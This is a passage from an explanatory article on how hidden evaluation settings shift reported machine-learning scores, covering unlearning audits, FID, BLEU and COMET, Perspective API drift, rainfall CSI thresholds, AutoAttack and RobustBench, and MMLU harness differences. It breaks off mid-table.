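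An evaluator can also make the network compute its statistics from the test images, sometimes accidentally by leaving it in training mode. Each prediction then depends on the other images in the batch, so the score can change with the batch size or the order of the test set. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) treats this as a form of adaptation to the test data and forbids it in its main comparison. An as-is evaluation should use the stored statistics for the same reason.

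### An audit of unlearned models

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training examples from a finished model without retraining it, for instance when people have asked a company to delete their photographs. An auditor checks the result by comparing the unlearned model with a reference model retrained from scratch without the removed examples. The auditor compares the two models' accuracy on the removed examples, the retained examples and the test set.

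A model that has forgotten the removed examples should be about as accurate on them as on test items, since both should be new to it. MU-Bench, a benchmark with many released unlearned models, therefore passes a model if the two accuracies differ by at most 5 points.

Unlearning can disturb the stored statistics of batch-normalized networks. In experiments for *PURGE* (2026), an unlearning method, the network received batches containing only images from the class it was supposed to forget. The running averages adjusted to that class, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 21.6% within a few hundred training steps. Freezing the stored statistics fixed the problem immediately.

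Shen and Li examined how much this matters for scores that others had published. They first checked checkpoints from MU-Bench and one other public release against their published accuracies, and kept the 263 that came within 2 points on each. Nearly all the failures involved one method, SalUn. For 54 of the 55 SalUn models that failed on CIFAR-10, accuracy matched on retained and test items but not on removed items. Shen and Li conclude that the release doesn't document which items were counted as removed for SalUn, so they left the method out of their counts.

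They then kept every weight identical and recomputed only the stored means and variances, using 8,000 of the training images that each model was supposed to remember. They did this ten times for 221 of the 263 checkpoints, with a new selection of images each time. A checkpoint counted as moved only if all ten refits raised its accuracy by more than 1.2 points, which was the typical spread between seeds in the main release. If a checkpoint's typical shift were exactly 1.2 points, each refit would be like a coin toss, and all ten would land above the line with probability

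$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.001.$$

The refits shifted accuracy on the removed items for 47 of the 221 checkpoints, on the retained items for 39 and on the test set for 40. The typical shift among the 47 was about 2.2 points, while most checkpoints stayed close to their published scores. The count depends on the chosen margin, and is 56 with a margin of 1.0 points and 31 with a margin of 1.5.

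The method that produced a checkpoint isn't enough to predict its shift. NegGrad's average shift on CIFAR-100 was small enough to count as equivalent to zero, but 8 of its 45 checkpoints shifted by more than the equivalence margin. An auditor approving a particular file therefore needs a claim about that file rather than about the method that produced it.

The likely cause is that unlearning changed the weights and left the stored statistics out of date. Another possible explanation is that the statistics still contained traces of the removed data. Shen and Li tested this on 20 checkpoints by swapping removed images into the set used for the refit. Accuracy on the removed items changed by only 0.015 points with a realistic share of removed images, and by 0.057 points with all of them. The shifts were much larger in checkpoints whose stored statistics had drifted further from what any refit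 would give.

Few pass/fail verdicts changed. In one clear case, a model's accuracies on removed and test items differed by 4.14 points as released and by 5.73 after the refit, which turned a pass into a fail. Fourteen verdicts changed at first, and twelve of these still changed when Shen and Li started from the published accuracy instead of their own measurement. Four changes were larger than the effect of refitting models from which nothing had been removed (about 0.7 points). Only two changes met both conditions and held in all ten refits. Shen and Li also built 45 unlearned models designed to be close to the 5-point limit. Refitting moved 20 of them substantially but changed no verdict.

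Shen and Li accept the fair objection that an auditor should judge a file as its developers released it, and they describe their refit as a second defensible convention, not a correction. If refitting changes a verdict, that shows only that the verdict depends on a choice nobody recorded. The choice affects the two sides of an audit unequally. In the release that included retrained reference models, refitting changed the references' accuracy by 0.014 points on average and that of one unlearning method by 1.9 points. Shen and Li recommend that developers keep the released statistics and report how much the score changes under a named refit.

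Shen and Li first prepared the images for the refit with the benchmark's test preprocessing, but they should have used its training preprocessing, which crops and flips images at random. On a model that had not been through unlearning, the refit lowered test accuracy by 2.550 points with test preprocessing and by 0.077 points with training preprocessing. Correcting the mistake cut the largest average shift for any method from 5.02 points to 2.47. The release also included a configuration file that contradicted the training script, and the script was the more reliable of the two.

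None of this applies to models without batch normalization. Most language models use layer normalization or a similar method, which computes its statistics from each input and stores nothing. Shen and Li also tested the numbers that a quantized model uses to convert its intermediate values into 8-bit integers, since developers fit these to data too. Refitting them moved none of 118 checkpoints past the margin, including 47 with layer normalization. The problem is therefore narrow, but of the 19 unlearning papers Shen and Li found that compared batch-normalized networks with a retrained reference, only four mentioned the stored statistics.

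### Reference statistics inside a metric

Statistics from a dataset can also be part of the metric. A model that generates pictures has no correct answers to match, so researchers usually compare its pictures as a group with a group of real ones. The usual metric is Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It works like this:

1. Generate many pictures, usually 50,000.
2. Run them through Inception-v3, an older image classifier, and record 2,048 internal values (features) for each picture.
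3. Compute the mean of each feature, and the covariances, which describe how much the features vary and how they vary together.
4. Compare these with the same statistics for real pictures.

If $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the means and covariances for the real pictures, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are those for the generated ones, then

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

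where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better. With a single feature, the second term becomes $\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_g^2 - 2\sigma_r\sigma_g$, which is a perfect square, so

$$\text{FID} = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2.$$

Suppose that generator A's pictures have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and generator B's have a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.0. Two teams have computed slightly different reference statistics:

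| Reference (mean, standard deviation) | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.0) | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| (0.1, 1.1) | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Generator A's score halves when the reference changes, and the ranking of A and B reverses, though neither generator has changed. Someone who took A's score from one paper and B's from another could conclude that either generator is better.

### Resizing inside the metric

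Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so FID software has to resize both the real and the generated images. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, showed that the resizing method can change FID more than the choice of model does. When an image shrinks from 1,024 pixels across to 299, each new pixel should average all the old pixels it covers. The FID programs for PyTorch and TensorFlow averaged only a few neighboring pixels however much the image shrank, which left jagged edges and noise, an effect known as aliasing.

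Parmar and colleagues resized a collection of real face photographs in different ways. They also scored pictures from StyleGAN2, a face generator, without retraining it. Their baseline was the bicubic method in the Pillow library, which averages pixels properly.

| Resizing method | Real faces against the same faces resized with the baseline | StyleGAN2 with this method, real faces with the baseline | Both groups with this method |
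|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow, bicubic (baseline) | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Pillow, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| No averaging | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

The first column compares the same photographs with each other, so its scores should all be zero. But the real faces resized with PyTorch score worse against themselves than StyleGAN2's generated faces do under the baseline. The scores of competing methods on this dataset typically differed by less than 1.

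Resizing the reference and generated images with different methods distorted the score far more than using a poor method for both. This mismatch can easily happen in a re-evaluation, because one team often publishes the reference statistics and another resizes its generated images with different software. Even when the methods match, the scores in the last column vary by about 0.3, and the worst resizing method gives the best score. In other tests, the choice of method also changed which checkpoint or model scored best.

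File compression has similar effects. Saving the real faces as JPEGs at Pillow's default quality, at 256 pixels across, gave an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed originals, although the two sets look almost the same. For a StyleGAN2 model trained on church photographs that were already JPEGs, compressing the generated pictures improved the FID from 4.00 to 3.48. The model had not fully learned to reproduce compression artifacts, so adding them afterwards brought its pictures closer to the reference.

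Parmar and colleagues released clean-fid, a program that resizes images properly and comes with reference statistics for common datasets. Not everyone has adopted it, partly because scores from before and after switching can't be compared.

### Where reference statistics come from now

Most recent papers reuse a reference file that an earlier team released. For ImageNet, a common one comes with the evaluation code of ADM, an image generator from OpenAI. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) and *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) both use it. The second paper warns that the ADM code also supplies stored features from 10,000 real images, which are meant for other metrics, not for FID.

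*Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) reuses the established dataset statistics to keep its scores comparable with those of earlier papers. The scores are comparable only if those papers used the same statistics, which is often hard to tell. *Adversarial Flow Models* notes that many earlier papers don't explain how they ran their evaluations.

The dataset's name isn't enough to identify the right reference file. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) compares models built from several earlier generators and lists the source of every reference file. For CIFAR-10, it uses a file from the developers of either the EDM generator or Rectified Flow, depending on which generator each model was built from. For ImageNet, it uses a file that came with the JiT generator, not ADM's.

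For two groups of models, the researchers found no released statistics, so they rebuilt them from the training images used in earlier work, for example 25,000 celebrity portraits from one collection and 60,000 faces from another. Following EDM, they also scored each model three times with different random seeds and reported the lowest FID. A single set of images generated from one of these checkpoints is therefore likely to have a slightly worse FID, even with the right reference file.

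A single paper may also use two versions of the metric. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) used the JiT statistics for its reported FID and a different program, with ADM's reference images, to monitor training. It warns that the second program's figure is "not the official FID". *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) used a different implementation of the Inception network for each of its two families of generators. Comparisons within a family are therefore sound, but FID gives little indication of how a model in one family compares with a model in the other.

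Text-to-image generators usually need a different reference set. *ROAD* (2026) used clean-fid with a fixed list of 10,000 photographs from COCO's 2014 validation set and one caption for each. It evaluated competing public models with the same captions, photographs and software, as a fair re-evaluation requires. However, it also saved a checkpoint of its own model every 500 training steps and kept the one with the lowest FID, which gives that model an advantage if that FID was computed on the same 10,000 photographs.

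The number of generated images also affects FID, because statistics from fewer images are less accurate and the errors tend to increase the distance. *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) compared eight pairs of scores and found that FID was on average 0.66 higher with 25,000 images than with 50,000. The ranking stayed the same, so using the smaller number matters little if every model uses it. In *AlphaFlow* (2025), generating exactly 50 images for each ImageNet class, instead of choosing classes at random, lowered FID by up to 10%.

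### What a lower distance means

Even with matching software, the choice of reference pictures affects which generated pictures get good FID scores. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, note that researchers rarely justify this choice and often inherit it from earlier benchmarks. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with six reference datasets. For each dataset, they generated pictures from matching prompts with 15 to 50 refinement steps. More steps generally produced better pictures, according to a model trained to predict human preferences.

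As the generated pictures got better, FID improved when measured against two collections of faces but worsened when measured against ImageNet, COCO and a set of Flickr photographs. Faces resemble one another, so FID mostly reflected how realistic each picture was. The other collections are far more varied, so FID depended more on how much of that variety the generated pictures covered, which could shrink as individual pictures improved.

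Lee and Pak's explanation is plausible, but they tested only one generator, and the prompts changed along with the reference set. The results are still a good reason not to compare FID across datasets or treat a small improvement on a varied dataset as proof of better pictures.

A generator can get a better FID than real photographs. ImageNet FID normally uses statistics from the training set, and *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng et al., 2026) reports that ImageNet's validation photographs score 1.68 against them. Yang and colleagues then trained existing generators further to reduce this distance directly, and reached an FID of 0.72. This is similar to training a model on its test items, because the training used the same statistics as the metric.

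To check what low FID scores meant, Yang and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance with six different networks, divided each result by the distance for the real validation photographs, and averaged the six ratios. The validation photographs score exactly 1 on this scale, while three generators with an FID of 0.72 scored between 4.86 and 10.18. Yang and colleagues also generated new pictures from other teams' released checkpoints and scored them with the same software, instead of copying published figures. People asked to choose between real photographs and generated pictures preferred the real ones more often, even against the best generator tested.

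## Metrics, scoring rules and stronger tests

FID is one of many metrics whose names leave important settings unspecified. Two evaluators can report different scores for the same outputs from the same checkpoint because one of them splits text into words differently, uses a newer version of the scoring software or sets a different threshold. Evaluators can measure this effect by rescoring the saved outputs, without running the model again.

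### Translation scores and word boundaries

For many years the standard metric for machine translation was BLEU, which compares a system's translation with a human one, called the reference. Let $p_n$ be the share of the runs of $n$ consecutive words in the system's translation that also occur in the reference. The score is

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times B \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},$$

where $B$ is 1, or less if the translation is shorter than the reference.

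The formula's result depends on how a program called a tokenizer splits text into words. Suppose the system writes "a rich-text editor" and the reference has "a rich-text file". If the tokenizer keeps "rich-text" as one word, two of the system's three words match, so $p_1$ is 67%. If it splits "rich-text" into "rich" and "text", three of four words match, so the same translation gets a $p_1$ of 75%.

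Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured the effect on one system's translations from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation. Post prepared both the translations and the references in four ways, for twelve language pairs. These are four of the pairs:

| Preparation | English to German | German to English | English to Russian | English to Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
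| Common tokenizer | 25.8 | 31.2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| The same, with compounds split | 26.1 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 22.6 |
| The conference's own tokenizer | 26.6 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| Common tokenizer, rare words replaced by a placeholder | 26.5 | 31.4 | 33.8 | 25.4 |

Across the first three rows, the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged about 1.0 point over the twelve pairs and reached 1.8 for German to English. Many papers reported smaller gains than that for a new method. Switching from the common tokenizer to the conference's raises the score by 1.8 points for German to English but lowers it by 1.3 for English to Russian, so adding a constant won't convert one kind of score into the other.

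Systems at the time often replaced rare words with a placeholder. The last row simulates the mistake of doing this to the reference as well, which lets any rare word match any other and adds 3.2 points for Finnish. Post had found a similar error in an early version of his own workflow, where processing the reference had shifted scores by half a point.

Other settings matter as much. Ignoring capital letters and using the conference's tokenizer together raise the German-to-English score from 31.2 to 34.2. Scoring one system's Finnish output against two reference translations instead of one raises it from 22.04 to 25.25. Post checked seven well-known papers and could not determine the exact settings for four of them, including the paper that introduced the Transformer.

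Parsing researchers had avoided this problem for almost thirty years by sharing one scoring program and one settings file. Post wrote a similar program for translation, sacreBLEU. It downloads the references itself, so users can't alter them, and applies the conference's tokenizer. It also prints a short string that records the test set, the number of references, the treatment of capitals, the tokenizer and the program's version. The string needs to include the test set because the 2014 English–German set exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences.

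A newer kind of translation metric is itself a trained model, so it has a checkpoint and software of its own. COMET, a widely used example, predicts how good a person would find a translation. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) scored the same translations with two versions of its software:

| Translation direction | Version 1.1.2 | Version 2.2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.796 | 0.837 |
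| English to Chinese | 0.911 | 0.862 |
| German to English | 0.851 | 0.855 |
| Chinese to English | 0.795 | 0.803 |

The researchers also used an older version of Python with the older software. The Python version is unlikely to explain the differences, since two newer versions of Python gave identical scores with version 2.2.2.

### A scorer that changes without notice

An evaluator can reinstall an old version of COMET, but Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, never let users call earlier versions of its free Perspective API. Perspective rates how likely a text is to strike readers as rude or disrespectful, on a scale from 0 to 1, and researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5. Jigsaw retrained the underlying model from time to time and did not announce every change.

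Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored old texts with Perspective, starting with RealToxicityPrompts. This 2020 dataset contains about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models continue them offensively. Perspective rated 21,744 of the openings as toxic in 2020 and 11,676 of the same openings as toxic in February 2023. The paper reports a 49% drop, but its own counts give 46%.

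They then rescored the saved outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for about six months. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and climbed from 35th place to 23rd. Another OpenAI model fell three places although its figure stayed at 10.1%. The texts were the same, so the whole change came from the scorer. The least toxic models stayed near the top. Many of these came from Cohere, where the study's authors work.

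Scores in the middle of that ranking were close together, so small changes moved models a long way. The effect on individual methods could be larger. For UDDIA, a technique for making language models less offensive, one toxicity measure fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when it was rescored only months after publication. The UDDIA paper had taken the scores for competing methods from an earlier paper. When researchers compare fresh scores for their own method with inherited scores for others, their method can appear better only because the newer scorer is more lenient.

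Researchers also often mixed versions within a single paper. They kept the 2020 scores that determine which openings belong to the toxic group, and obtained new scores only for the models' continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this made the models look less toxic than scoring both with the current version.

Rescoring text with the Perspective API will soon be impossible, because Jigsaw will keep the service active only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, and they have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Others can use this archive to study how Perspective rated those texts, but not to score a new model's output, so nobody will be able to add a model to an old Perspective-based comparison.

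### Thresholds in weather forecasting

Some metrics count only events above a fixed threshold, such as very heavy rain. A model can score badly on these metrics because its amounts are slightly too low, even if it puts the rain in the right places. *A Free Knob*, published in September 2026, measured how much this affects comparisons between released models that forecast rain from radar images.

The metric in question is the Critical Success Index (CSI):

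$$\text{CSI} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}.$$

Suppose very heavy rain falls in 100 blocks of a map. Forecast A predicts it in 20 blocks and is right every time, so its CSI is 20/(20 + 80 + 0) = 0.20. Forecast B predicts it in 100 blocks and is right in 50, so its CSI is 50/(50 + 50 + 50) = 0.33. B scores higher although half of its warnings are false. The ratio of predicted to observed events, which the study calls the frequency bias, is 0.2 for A and 1.0 for B.

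Forecasts like A are common because developers often train models to minimize squared error. When a model is unsure where a storm will go, it minimizes the expected error by predicting an average of the possibilities, which smooths away the peaks. Many papers also use max pooling, which counts a block of 16 by 16 pixels as an event if any pixel in it crosses the threshold. Sharp observed storms then fill many more blocks than smooth forecasts do.

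The researchers ran released checkpoints through one shared procedure on SEVIR, a collection of radar images of storms. Their main test case was CasCast, in which one network makes a smooth forecast and a second adds sharp detail. For the first network, the re-run came within 2.8% of every published score. The full system scored a CSI of 0.3069, 8.0% higher than the published 0.2841. The researchers' selection of test images differed somewhat from the original, so they treat these comparisons as a check on their procedure and don't claim an exact reproduction. They also found that the developers' script uses a sampling setting that a reader of the CasCast paper could easily leave out, and that leaving it out changes the score.

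They then adjusted each system's rain amounts with a curve fitted on separate storms, so that the amounts followed the same overall distribution as the observed ones. The curve never changes which of two pixels has more rain, so it can't improve a forecast's idea of where the rain is heaviest. It required no retraining. The table shows differences in CSI at the highest threshold, which only about one pixel in 1,238 exceeds:

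| Comparison | As released | After adjusting both |
|---|---|---|
| Full CasCast against its own first stage | +109.1% | +12.9% |
| Full CasCast against EarthFormer | +47.4% | +18.9% |
| CasCast's first stage against EarthFormer | −29.5% | +5.3% |
| EarthFormer against repeating the last radar image | +8.2% | +31.3% |

EarthFormer is an earlier forecasting model, and CasCast's first stage uses the same network design. The two checkpoints differ only in how their developers trained them, so the raw 29.5% gap is not evidence of a better design. The adjustment can also reveal an advantage, as the last row shows. Repeating the last image keeps the storm's peaks, so its frequency bias is already close to 1 and it gains almost nothing from the adjustment.

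Comparing six systems in pairs, with five ways of pooling and six thresholds, gives 450 comparisons. The adjustment reversed which system was ahead in 64 of them, and in 46 of those the 95% intervals excluded zero both before and after. The comparisons are far from independent, because the same six systems appear throughout. The researchers also found reversals outside this dataset. For heavy rain three days ahead, the AI model FuXi was behind a leading conventional forecast before the adjustment and ahead afterwards.

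Predicting the right amount of rain is a real skill, so a forecaster who must issue flood warnings may reasonably prefer the raw score to the adjusted one. The result also depends on how the adjustment works. Two other versions put full CasCast 5.5% and 6.5% behind its own first stage instead of 12.9% ahead, so the study can't settle whether the second stage places heavy rain better. It does show that most of the published advantage at this threshold can come from the amounts alone. When the researchers tried a similar adjustment on a model that outlines objects in photographs, the average score barely changed, because the model already marked about the right number of pixels for most kinds of object.

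### Why a weak test overstates robustness

In the cases so far, the evaluator applies the scoring rule to fixed outputs. For some properties, the evaluator must instead search for inputs on which the model fails, and the score depends on the quality of that search.

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then fail when somebody changes each pixel by an amount too small for people to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and the search for one an attack. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. For $N$ pictures $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ and a classifier $f$,

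$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\right].$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the picture and $\varepsilon$ is the most that any color value may change. The bracket is 1 if the predicted label is still right and 0 if it is wrong, so one successful change is enough to count the picture as a failure. A common limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

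Evaluators can't try every permitted change, so they run an attack and count the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound on $R$, because a better attack might succeed on some of those pictures. Adding attacks can lower this bound but not raise it. Suppose a classifier labels 85 of 100 pictures correctly and an attack succeeds on 30 of those, which leaves 55%. If a second attack succeeds on 10 of the remaining 55, the robust accuracy is at most 45%.

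The most popular attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from an image and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes two ways it can fail. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice makes the search ineffective. It also measures error with cross-entropy, which flattens out when the classifier is extremely confident, so the computer rounds the slope to zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

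They demonstrated the second failure on a published CIFAR-10 model by dividing all of its outputs by a constant. This didn't change the model's decisions, but it made PGD much more effective, which showed that the model had seemed robust partly because its outputs were large.

### Four attacks on 49 models

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a fixed test called AutoAttack:

- an improved PGD that adjusts its own step size
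- the same attack with an error measure that doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs
- an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and uses only the classifier's outputs, so a misleading slope can't stop it

A picture counts as correctly labeled only if all four attacks fail. The settings stay the same for every model, so an evaluator has nothing to tune.

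They applied the test to 49 models from recent papers on defenses against such attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for 8. These five show the range:

| Defense | Test pictures | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, reported | Robust accuracy, four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (training on attacked pictures) | CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
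| The same, with extra unlabeled pictures | CIFAR-10 | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Local linearization | CIFAR-10 | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial interpolation | CIFAR-10 | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Kernelized manifold mapping | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.86% | 64.25% | 0.00% |

The third row is the exception: its developers had run a PGD attack with 180 restarts, and Croce and Hein's test came within 0.03 points of their result with much less computation. The fourth model originally scored higher than the first two, but it scored lower than both on the stronger test. Differences in BLEU settings usually shift scores by a point or two, whereas a weak attack can make an almost useless defense appear to be the best available.

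Croce and Hein tested the original checkpoints where they were public or the developers sent them, and retrained the other models with the developers' code. A retrained model's lower score could come from the new training run as well as from the stronger test. One of the 13 large drops, from 15.5% to 0.26%, was for a retrained model. But at least four of the eight drops of more than 30 points were for public checkpoints, so retraining doesn't explain the main result.

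Some papers had also measured robust accuracy on only part of the test set, while Croce and Hein used all of it, except for ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images. An accuracy near 50% measured on 1,000 images can easily be off by 3 points by chance, which may explain some of the smaller gaps. But 48 of the 49 scores went down, and chance alone would have raised about as many as it lowered.

### From one re-evaluation to a leaderboard

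Croce and Hein tested one set of models at one time. With other researchers, they then built RobustBench, a permanent leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Under the rules in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), developers must describe their method in a public paper and share the checkpoint with the maintainers, who run the test themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a model based on its developers' own AutoAttack result, but they mark it as unverified and can remove it if they never receive the checkpoint.

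The project also stores more than 80 of the checkpoints in one library, with the developers' permission. Even public checkpoints can be awkward to run, because each may have its own input scaling and slight changes to the network. The library handles these differences, so anyone can load a stored model with two lines of code and attack it again.

RobustBench excludes classifiers whose gradient with respect to the input is generally zero, classifiers that behave randomly, and classifiers that run an optimization each time they label an image. Such designs often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust, and no standard test works well on them. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard, since a good defense could be of an excluded kind.

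Another risk of a fixed test is that developers can end up building defenses that beat those four attacks in particular. The maintainers therefore welcome adaptive attacks, which are designed for one specific defense. The software also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than a further 0.2 points. Square Attack has less information than the other three, so it shouldn't find many failures that they missed. If it does, the slopes are probably misleading.

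This rule came from the case of a model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, with Square Attack contributing more than 10 points of the drop. When the maintainers ran Square Attack again with 30 random starts instead of one, the figure fell to 7.40%, so AutoAttack's estimate was still 11 points too high. The RobustBench site aims to show each model's best known robust accuracy, meaning the lowest figure any attack has produced.

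### Is the test representative?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that AutoAttack, the RobustBench leaderboard's main test, is a poor guide to practical security. They attacked ordinary classifiers with several methods, then trained a simple program to detect the altered pictures from their frequency patterns. On CIFAR-10, one version of this detector caught every picture altered by AutoAttack. It missed 53% of those altered by DeepFool and 43% of those altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, two older methods that look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. AutoAttack's changes were easier to detect in larger pictures. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 pixels across, the detector missed 11% of the pictures altered by AutoAttack, compared with about 4% at 64 pixels.

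Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the permitted changes are unrealistically large and that results on tiny pictures may not carry over to real applications. The warning about tiny pictures is fair, because the leaderboard's best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10. The claim about unrealistically large changes is less convincing, because they tested their detector only against attacks that ignored it. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for changes that fool both it and the classifier. Many of the defenses in the 2020 re-evaluation had looked strong for much the same reason.

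The criticism also concerns the usefulness of robust accuracy, and doesn't settle whether RobustBench measures it correctly. Croce and colleagues agree that a high score doesn't guarantee safety in real use, and describe resistance to these small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

### Where the leaderboard stands

The copy of the project's documentation on the *robustbench* page of Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, ranks a model from a 2024 paper first on CIFAR-10, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% ordinary accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model under the same limit in the 2020 re-evaluation had 59.53% robust accuracy. It is still listed with that score, but now ranks 35th. Because the test and the stored weights have stayed the same, the 14-point difference reflects better models rather than a change in the evaluation.

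Shared software can still contain errors. In May 2022 the maintainers corrected their test of ImageNet models on photographs degraded by blur, noise and other effects. The program had been enlarging and then cropping pictures that were already the right size. Although every model had received the same faulty input, the correction swapped the top two models in the ranking.

The list may also be out of date. When Ecosyste.ms last checked, at the end of August 2025, the code had not changed since March 31. The top entry is therefore the best model submitted by then, and stronger ones may exist.

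## Language models: prompts, evaluation software and tool formats

RobustBench can use one fixed test because every classifier on it takes an image and returns a label. A language model's input and output are both text, so its evaluator must also choose how to word each question and how to judge the reply. Most evaluators leave these choices to a harness, the software that feeds test items to a model and scores its answers. Two harnesses can give the same checkpoint very different scores on the same questions.

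### From a question to a score

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a school science question that asks what Earth's core is mostly made of, with the options A. basalt, B. iron, C. magma and D. quartz. The harness first turns the question into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt may open with an instruction, introduce the question with "Question:" or "Q:", and label the options "A." or "(A)". It usually ends with "Answer:", so that the answer naturally comes next.

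The harness then usually puts worked examples (questions with their correct answers) before the real question to show the model what a reply should look like. MMLU, a widely used test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, comes with five fixed examples. For other tests, evaluators have used from zero to 25 examples and chosen them in different ways.

Next, the harness reads the answer. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, it might give these (invented) probabilities after "Answer:".

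| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Iron | 0.40 |
| B | 0.25 |
| C | 0.15 |
| A | 0.05 |
| D | 0.05 |

Suppose the correct answer to a four-option question is B, iron, and a model gives B the highest probability of the four letters but writes "Iron" as its reply. A harness that compares the letter probabilities marks the model right, while one that looks for a letter in the reply marks it wrong. A looser text search would accept "Iron". Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes a similar case in which the model's most probable word was "Zygote". The model earned a point under letter comparison but not under text matching.

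Some harnesses don't show the model the options. In this cloze format, the harness puts each option after "Answer:" in turn and computes the probability of the whole text. This puts long answers at a disadvantage, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The right answer, "via protein transporters called GLUT4", has 37 characters, and the wrong answer "via hexokinase" has 14. If the logarithms of their probabilities were −9 and −6, the harness would choose the wrong answer. If it divided each logarithm by the number of characters, the right answer would get −0.24 and the wrong one −0.43, so the harness would choose the right answer.

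Harnesses correct for length in several ways. If $P(a \mid q)$ is the probability of answer $a$ after question $q$, they may rank the answers by

$$\ln P(a \mid q), \qquad \frac{\ln P(a \mid q)}{\text{length of } a}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \ln \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid \text{"Answer:"})},$$

where the length is in tokens or characters. The last formula measures how much more probable the question makes the answer. The choice among them can matter by several points. In the forum thread *Score gap in arc challenge*, a maintainer reran one model on a set of science questions and got 62.0% without a length correction and 64.9% with one.

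Finally, the harness averages the results. Suppose a test has 1,500 law questions, of which a model gets 50% right, and 100 astronomy questions, of which it gets 90% right. Averaging over all questions gives 52.5%, while averaging the two subject scores gives 70%. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who maintain EleutherAI's widely used harness lm-eval, report in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) that the difference on MMLU is smaller but still several points. They consider the average over all questions the correct one. Many papers don't report which average they used.

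Free-form answers are hard to mark automatically because the same correct answer can be worded in many ways. Biderman and colleagues point out that the best automatic tools for recognizing these variations are language models, which are also what is being tested. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but evaluators often have to score them by text matching because many companies that host models don't reveal token probabilities.

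### One LLaMA model, three MMLU scores

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, noticed that its top model, LLaMA, scored far lower on MMLU than the LLaMA paper had reported. The leaderboard ran on EleutherAI's harness, while LLaMA's developers had adapted the code written by MMLU's creators. Hugging Face ran eight models through both programs and through HELM, a harness from Stanford University. These are five of them:

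| Model | MMLU's original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
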